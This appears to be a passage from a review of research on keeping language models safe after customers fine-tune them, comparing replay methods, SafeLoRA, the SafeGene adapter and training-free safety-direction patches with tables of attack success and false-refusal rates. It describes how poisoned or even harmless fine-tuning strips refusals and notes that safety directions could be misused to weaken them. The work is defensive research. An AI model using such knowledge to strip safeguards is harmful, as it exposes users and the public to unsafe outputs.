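*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as forgetting, with safety training as the first task and training on the customer's data as the second. Researchers have developed many methods to limit forgetting, though rarely with safety in mind. Alssum and colleagues adapted six of these methods.

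| Method | Type | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | Regularisation | Penalises changes to the weights that mattered most in safety training |
| LwF | Regularisation | Penalises changes in the model's activations on the customer's own examples |
| A-GEM | Replay | Uses stored safety examples to correct updates that would make the model less safe |
| DER | Replay | Trains the model to keep its original predictions on stored safety examples |
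| Refresh Learning | Replay | Trains on stored safety examples, with a brief step of deliberate forgetting before each update |
| MagMax | Merging | After training, compares how far each weight had moved by the end of each task and keeps the larger change |

Regularisation adds a penalty for moving away from the original model. In elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a weight that mattered 100 times as much as another in safety training gets 100 times the penalty for the same change.

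A-GEM compares the update computed from the customer's examples with the one computed from the stored safety examples. Suppose these are (3, −2) and (0, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives −2. A negative result means that the customer's update would make the model worse on the safety examples, so A-GEM removes the conflicting part and applies (3, 0).

DER stands for Dark Experience Replay. It minimises

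L = CE(customer's examples) + λ · average ‖f(x) − z‖².

The first term, cross-entropy, is the ordinary training loss. In the second, the safety term, x is a stored harmful request with its refusal, z contains the scores the safe model gave to every possible next token before the customer's training began, and f(x) contains the current model's scores. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the safety term.

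Suppose the safe model gave "Sorry" a score of 4 and "Sure" a score of 1, or probabilities of about 95% and 5%. After some of the customer's training, both scores are 2, so the words are equally likely. The penalty is (2 − 4)² + (2 − 1)² = 5, and training to reduce it pushes the scores back towards 4 and 1. If the provider replayed only the text of the refusal, training would keep pushing "Sorry" towards 100%.

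### Harmless and poisoned customer data

Alssum and colleagues ran most of their tests on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They gave the base model safety training on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that look harmful. They then fine-tuned it on 5,000 mathematics problems, 5,000 film reviews to label as positive or negative, or 10,000 Python tasks. For the replay methods, they stored safety examples equal to 5% of the customer's data.

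The table gives the average attack success rate on three collections of harmful requests, followed by the percentage score on the customer's task.

| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% / 24.8 | 6.2% / 95.4 | 46.4% / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8% / 23.8 | 1.6% / 92.2 | 8.7% / 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7% / 20.4 | 2.1% / 94.5 | 4.3% / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9% / 22.6 | 1.6% / 95.4 | 0.4% / 20.7 |
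| DER | 0.5% / 22.0 | 0.7% / 94.4 | 0.5% / 18.9 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% / 22.0 | 0.2% / 87.3 | 0.0% / 20.1 |
| MagMax | 16.0% / 22.8 | 2.2% / 90.4 | 9.3% / 14.6 |

Fine-tuning on mathematics problems damaged safety far more here than in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, although both used problems from the same collection and this training lasted only three epochs. The starting models probably explain much of the difference, because Meta's finished chat model has had far more extensive safety training than a base model trained on 10,000 examples. A commercial model may therefore lose less safety under ordinary fine-tuning than these large losses suggest.

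All three replay methods kept the attack success rate below 2%. Judging by this table alone, A-GEM is arguably the best, because it kept the model nearly as safe as DER did and matched or beat DER's score on every task. EWC protected the model poorly on mathematics and lowered its code score by more than half.

DER's advantage appeared when Alssum and colleagues poisoned the customer's data by making 10% of the examples harmful. They also tested Lisa, an existing defence that alternates between the customer's data and safety data. The table shows the range of false refusal rates across the three tasks, measured on harmless requests that look harmful.

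| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.7% | 78.3% | 86.9% | 0.9–1.3% |
| A-GEM | 16.6% | 15.0% | 6.8% | Not reported |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 1.4–3.0% |
| Lisa | 1.8% | 6.6% | 1.2% | 8.5–23.5% |
| DER | 2.3% | 5.9% | 1.7% | 8.9–16.1% |

LwF's reported results look best overall, with low attack success and few false refusals, but its attack success rates may be a copying error because they are identical to those from the harmless data on all three tasks. LwF also failed when the share of harmful examples rose. With 20% harmful examples in the mathematics data, attacks succeeded 55.6% of the time against LwF, 3.9% against Lisa and 3.5% against DER. With 30%, DER's rate was still only 4.8%.

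Alssum and colleagues prefer DER because it never failed badly, although it wasn't the safest method on any task at the 10% level. When they repeated the mathematics test on Mistral-7B, the attack success rate was 7.1% with DER and 19.5% with Lisa. On Gemma-2B, Lisa had a lower attack success rate than DER (0.6% compared with 4.0%) but also a lower mathematics score (21.0 compared with 32.6).

Where each method gets its safety signal helps explain these results. A-GEM can remove a small conflict between two updates, but a harmful example pushes the model toward the opposite of a refusal, so the two updates conflict almost completely. LwF compares the old and new models only on the customer's examples. When many of those are harmful, the model has to keep its old activations while learning answers the old model would have refused to give. DER has a separate set of clean safety examples that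 the customer can't alter.

DER needs few stored examples. With 250, attacks on the poisoned mathematics model succeeded 2.3% of the time. With 50, which is 1% of the customer's data, they succeeded 3.5% of the time.

The false refusals are harder to judge because Alssum and colleagues don't report how often the model refused harmless requests before the customer's training. DER may have added to these refusals or just preserved them.

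### Three tasks in six orders

Customers often return with new data, and each round of training starts from the result of the last. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned two chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on three harmless tasks in sequence: completing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions, with 5,000 examples each. They tried all six orders. After every task, they checked the model's earlier protection again, which the test of AdaptiveGuard on ten attacks did not do.

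Without replay, the final attack success rate depended heavily on the order of the training datasets, ranging from 19.6% to 52.1% for Llama and from 57.9% to 76.2% for Mistral. Both models ended up least safe when the science questions came last. When Llama trained on the science questions first, that step raised its rate only from 5.8% to 10.4%, but its final rate averaged 47.7% across the two orders that ended with them. A provider therefore can't test each dataset separately and add up the risks.

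Order made little difference with DER++, which replays both the refusals and the original scores, and the final rate stayed between 0.8% and 2.1% on Llama and between 6.2% and 8.8% on Mistral.

The experiment doesn't show how much replay was necessary, because Ruellan and Benavides-Prado always used 500 safety examples for each 5,000 task examples. The test with 50 to 250 examples in *Unforgotten Safety* is better evidence of how much is needed, but it covers only one round of fine-tuning.

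The later study does show that what is replayed can matter a lot. For three of the six orders, the researchers compared replaying the text of safe answers, replaying the original model's scores, and replaying both. They measured false refusal rates on the same hard set of harmless requests as before.

| Training | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: false refusals | Llama: attack success | Llama: false refusals |
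|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Tasks and text of safe answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Tasks and original scores | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Tasks and both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Matching the original scores, as DER does, kept each model close to its original behaviour, including its faults. Mistral had answered about half of the harmful requests before any fine-tuning, and still did afterwards. Replaying the text made Mistral much safer than it had been originally, but it then refused two-thirds of the difficult harmless requests. DER's low rates in *Unforgotten Safety* therefore depend on the safety training that came first.

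The mix of replay examples affected this trade-off. The main set contained 70% harmful requests and 30% harmless ones. In two of the orders, an even split lowered Mistral's false refusals by 11 to 15 points but raised its attack success rate by 1 to 6 points.

Scores on the three customer tasks were similar with and without replay. Mistral's average code-completion score, for example, stayed between 53.2 and 54.1. A customer who tested only its own task would have no reason to suspect that the model now refused many more legitimate questions.

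### Repair with a reusable adapter

Replay has to happen during the customer's training. If the provider finds the damage afterwards, it can repeat the training with replay or try to repair the finished model.

SafeLoRA is one of the least demanding repairs and needs no safety examples. It compares versions of the original model with and without safety training, then adjusts the customer's weight changes to fit the difference. Its results have been mixed. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's test, it cut Llama's attack success rate from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised false refusals from 11.1% to 43.7%. The same setting made Mistral slightly less safe. A stricter setting returned Mistral to about its original attack success rate in the one order they tried.

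*SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) trains a safety adapter once and reuses it on many customers' models. Like a learned prefix, the adapter imitates a safer model, in this case the original model before any customer changed it.

To make the adapter, the provider damages a copy of the original model by fine-tuning it on 320 harmful examples. It then attaches an adapter to the copy and trains the adapter until the copy answers like the original again. Including harmless examples in the training limits the effect on ordinary answers. The adapter has a separate part for each of the model's layers, and the provider keeps only the parts for the 70% of layers that respond most strongly to harmful requests compared with harmless ones.

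For each customer's model, the provider then adjusts only the strength of each remaining part:

ΔW = α × ΔW_safe.

ΔW_safe is the correction for one layer and is now fixed, while α is the number that training adjusts. Every α starts at 1, and training penalises moving far from that value. A model with 30 layers would need 21 such numbers. Wang and colleagues used 64 harmful and 64 harmless examples to adjust them, compared with 3,000 safety examples to build the adapter.

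SafeGene was tested on five models with 1.5 billion to 9 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on four language tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic. On average, fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from 32.2% to 39.9%, and SafeGene lowered it to 28.4%. The reduction ranged from 4.4 percentage points on Llama-3-8B to 21.5 on the smallest Qwen model. Average accuracy on the customers' tasks stayed at about 90%.

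A rate of 28.4% would still be alarming in a commercial service, but the absolute figures depend heavily on the judge. On one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the main judge classified about 43% of attacks as successful after fine-tuning, while a second judge classified 80 of a sample of 2,400 answers, or about 3%, as successful attacks. With SafeGene, the second judge's count fell to 11, and the main judge's results also showed an improvement.

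The step that adapts SafeGene to each customer contributed little. Skipping it on Qwen2.5-7B, by leaving every α at 1, raised the attack success rate by 1 to 1.6 points. A provider with thousands of customers could reasonably skip it and attach the same adapter to every model with the same architecture.

Wang and colleagues compare the effort each method takes but give no figures. Building the adapter takes more work than SafeLoRA, but the provider does it once per model family and doesn't have to repeat any customer's training. Wang and colleagues didn't measure false refusals. Given the results with replay, a provider would need to measure them before using the adapter.

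### A patch computed without training

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) uses no training. It also tests its method on published models that other people had fine-tuned, whereas the other studies fine-tuned their own.

The method starts like a steering vector, with the original chat model's average activations for harmful prompts minus those for harmless ones. Scaling this difference to length 1 gives a direction v. The patch then changes a block of weights W by

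ΔW = λ v (vᵀW).

This increases the part of the block's output that lies along v by a fraction λ. If v is (1, 0) and λ is 0.2, the patch changes an output of (5, 3) to (6, 3) and leaves an output of (0, 3) unchanged. An ordinary steering vector would add the same amount to both outputs. Because the patch amplifies a signal that the fine-tuned model still produces, it can probably do little if fine-tuning has removed that signal.

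Han and Takahashi compute a separate direction for each layer in their main version. This took one to two minutes for a small model, using about 6,000 prompts and a single graphics processor. The operator can store the patch as an ordinary adapter, use it on any model from the same family and remove it later.

To find test models, Han and Takahashi started with about 2,700 public derivatives of four small models and favoured those with good documentation. They kept eight derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B and four of Qwen3-1.7B, and later added four from each of two larger models. The sample includes models for code and for calling software tools, and some whose makers deliberately weakened refusals. The sample isn't random, so its averages don't show how unsafe public models are in general.

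The table gives average scores from 0 to 100 for three of the four families. Higher is better in every column.

| Model | Harmful requests | Cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, original | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, derivatives | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, derivatives with patch | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 |
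| Qwen3-1.7B, original | 64.0 | 62.3 | 46.4 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, derivatives | 64.7 | 60.1 | 26.3 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, derivatives with patch | 68.2 | 69.0 | 24.4 | 22.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, original | 55.0 | 66.5 | 44.6 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, derivatives | 52.7 | 66.6 | 41.1 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, derivatives with patch | 58.3 | 69.6 | 33.5 | 40.5 |

Public fine-tuning didn't always make models less safe. The small Qwen derivatives were about as safe as the original on harmful requests, but they refused far more harmless ones. One of them is a version of the guard DynaGuard, which isn't meant for ordinary conversation. The Llama derivatives lost an average of 4.9 points on harmful requests, or 3.1 points excluding a version of the model from before its chat training.

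The patch raised the Llama derivatives' score on harmful requests by 8.5 points, putting them above the original model. Its side effects were clearer on the largest model, which accepted fewer harmless requests and lost some general ability. The small Llama models scored so low on general ability that the test could hardly have detected a further drop.

Despite these averages, three of the eight Llama derivatives got worse overall with the patch. For one of them, Han and Takahashi recomputed the directions using ordinary instructions as the harmless prompts, instead of questions from tests of false refusals and general knowledge. The overall change with the patch went from −1.8 points to +0.5. Ordinary instructions had also worked well as the safe texts in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' steering experiments.

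The scoring was also unreliable. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22% of items. Using a single judge instead could change the measured effect on harmful requests from an improvement to a loss. Some patched and unpatched answers received different verdicts even though they began almost identically. Han and Takahashi therefore treat the sizes of the gains as approximate.

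Checking whether fine-tuning has left a model's internal refusal direction intact has proved a poor substitute for this kind of testing. In Han and Takahashi's sample, the direction predicted neither how much a model had deteriorated nor how much the patch would help. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that replaying the text of safe answers moved Mistral's refusal direction much further from the original than matching scores did, yet the model trained with replay refused far more harmful requests.

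### What a provider can enforce

A provider can add replay to every training job on its own service, limit the number of epochs, and test the finished model for harmful answers and false refusals before the customer can use it. It can also attach a repair adapter or keep a separate guard. The customer can't remove any of these because the provider runs the model. Checking uploads for harmful examples also helps, but it wouldn't have stopped the damage from training on mathematics and code.

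Once the weights are public, anyone can train the model without replay and for as long as they like. A provider can publish a patch but can't make people install or keep it. Patches are therefore useful to a company that has downloaded a fine-tuned model and wants to make it safer before offering it to customers, but they can't stop someone who wants the model to be unsafe. Han and Takahashi also warn that people could misuse safety directions to weaken refusals, and recommend controlling the release of such files.

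Developers have tried to build resistance to malicious fine-tuning into the weights before release, but Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) found in *A Few Steps Further* that such defences generally erode as the fine-tuning continues.

### Harms missing from the safety data

None of these studies of replay and repair left a harm category out of the safety data and then tested the model on it. Alssum and colleagues, like Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, took their safety examples from one dataset and their test requests from others, but these collections cover many of the same harms. Han and Takahashi used 60% of the prompts in each benchmark to compute the patch and the rest to test it.

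Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also followed earlier practice in leaving copyright requests out of their main test. Including them would have been useful, because the guard LEG's performance dropped most on copyright when its training data didn't cover that category.

There is some indirect evidence that replay preserves refusals of more than the requests in the store. Fifty examples can cover only a small part of what a model has learned to refuse, yet they kept the attack success rate at 3.5% across three other collections of requests. Fine-tuning may weaken a general tendency to refuse, which a few examples can maintain. However, the model had already learned to refuse such requests in its original safety training, so the result provides little evidence about harms it had never learned to recognise.

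When a provider corrects its main model for a harm discovered after release, the versions it has already fine-tuned for customers still have the old behaviour. Replaying the old model's scores would preserve the fault, just as it preserved Mistral's willingness to answer harmful requests. The provider would have to add examples of the new harm to its safety data and train each customer's version again, or build a new repair adapter from the corrected model. Wang and colleagues tested their adapter only on restoring behaviour that the original model already had.
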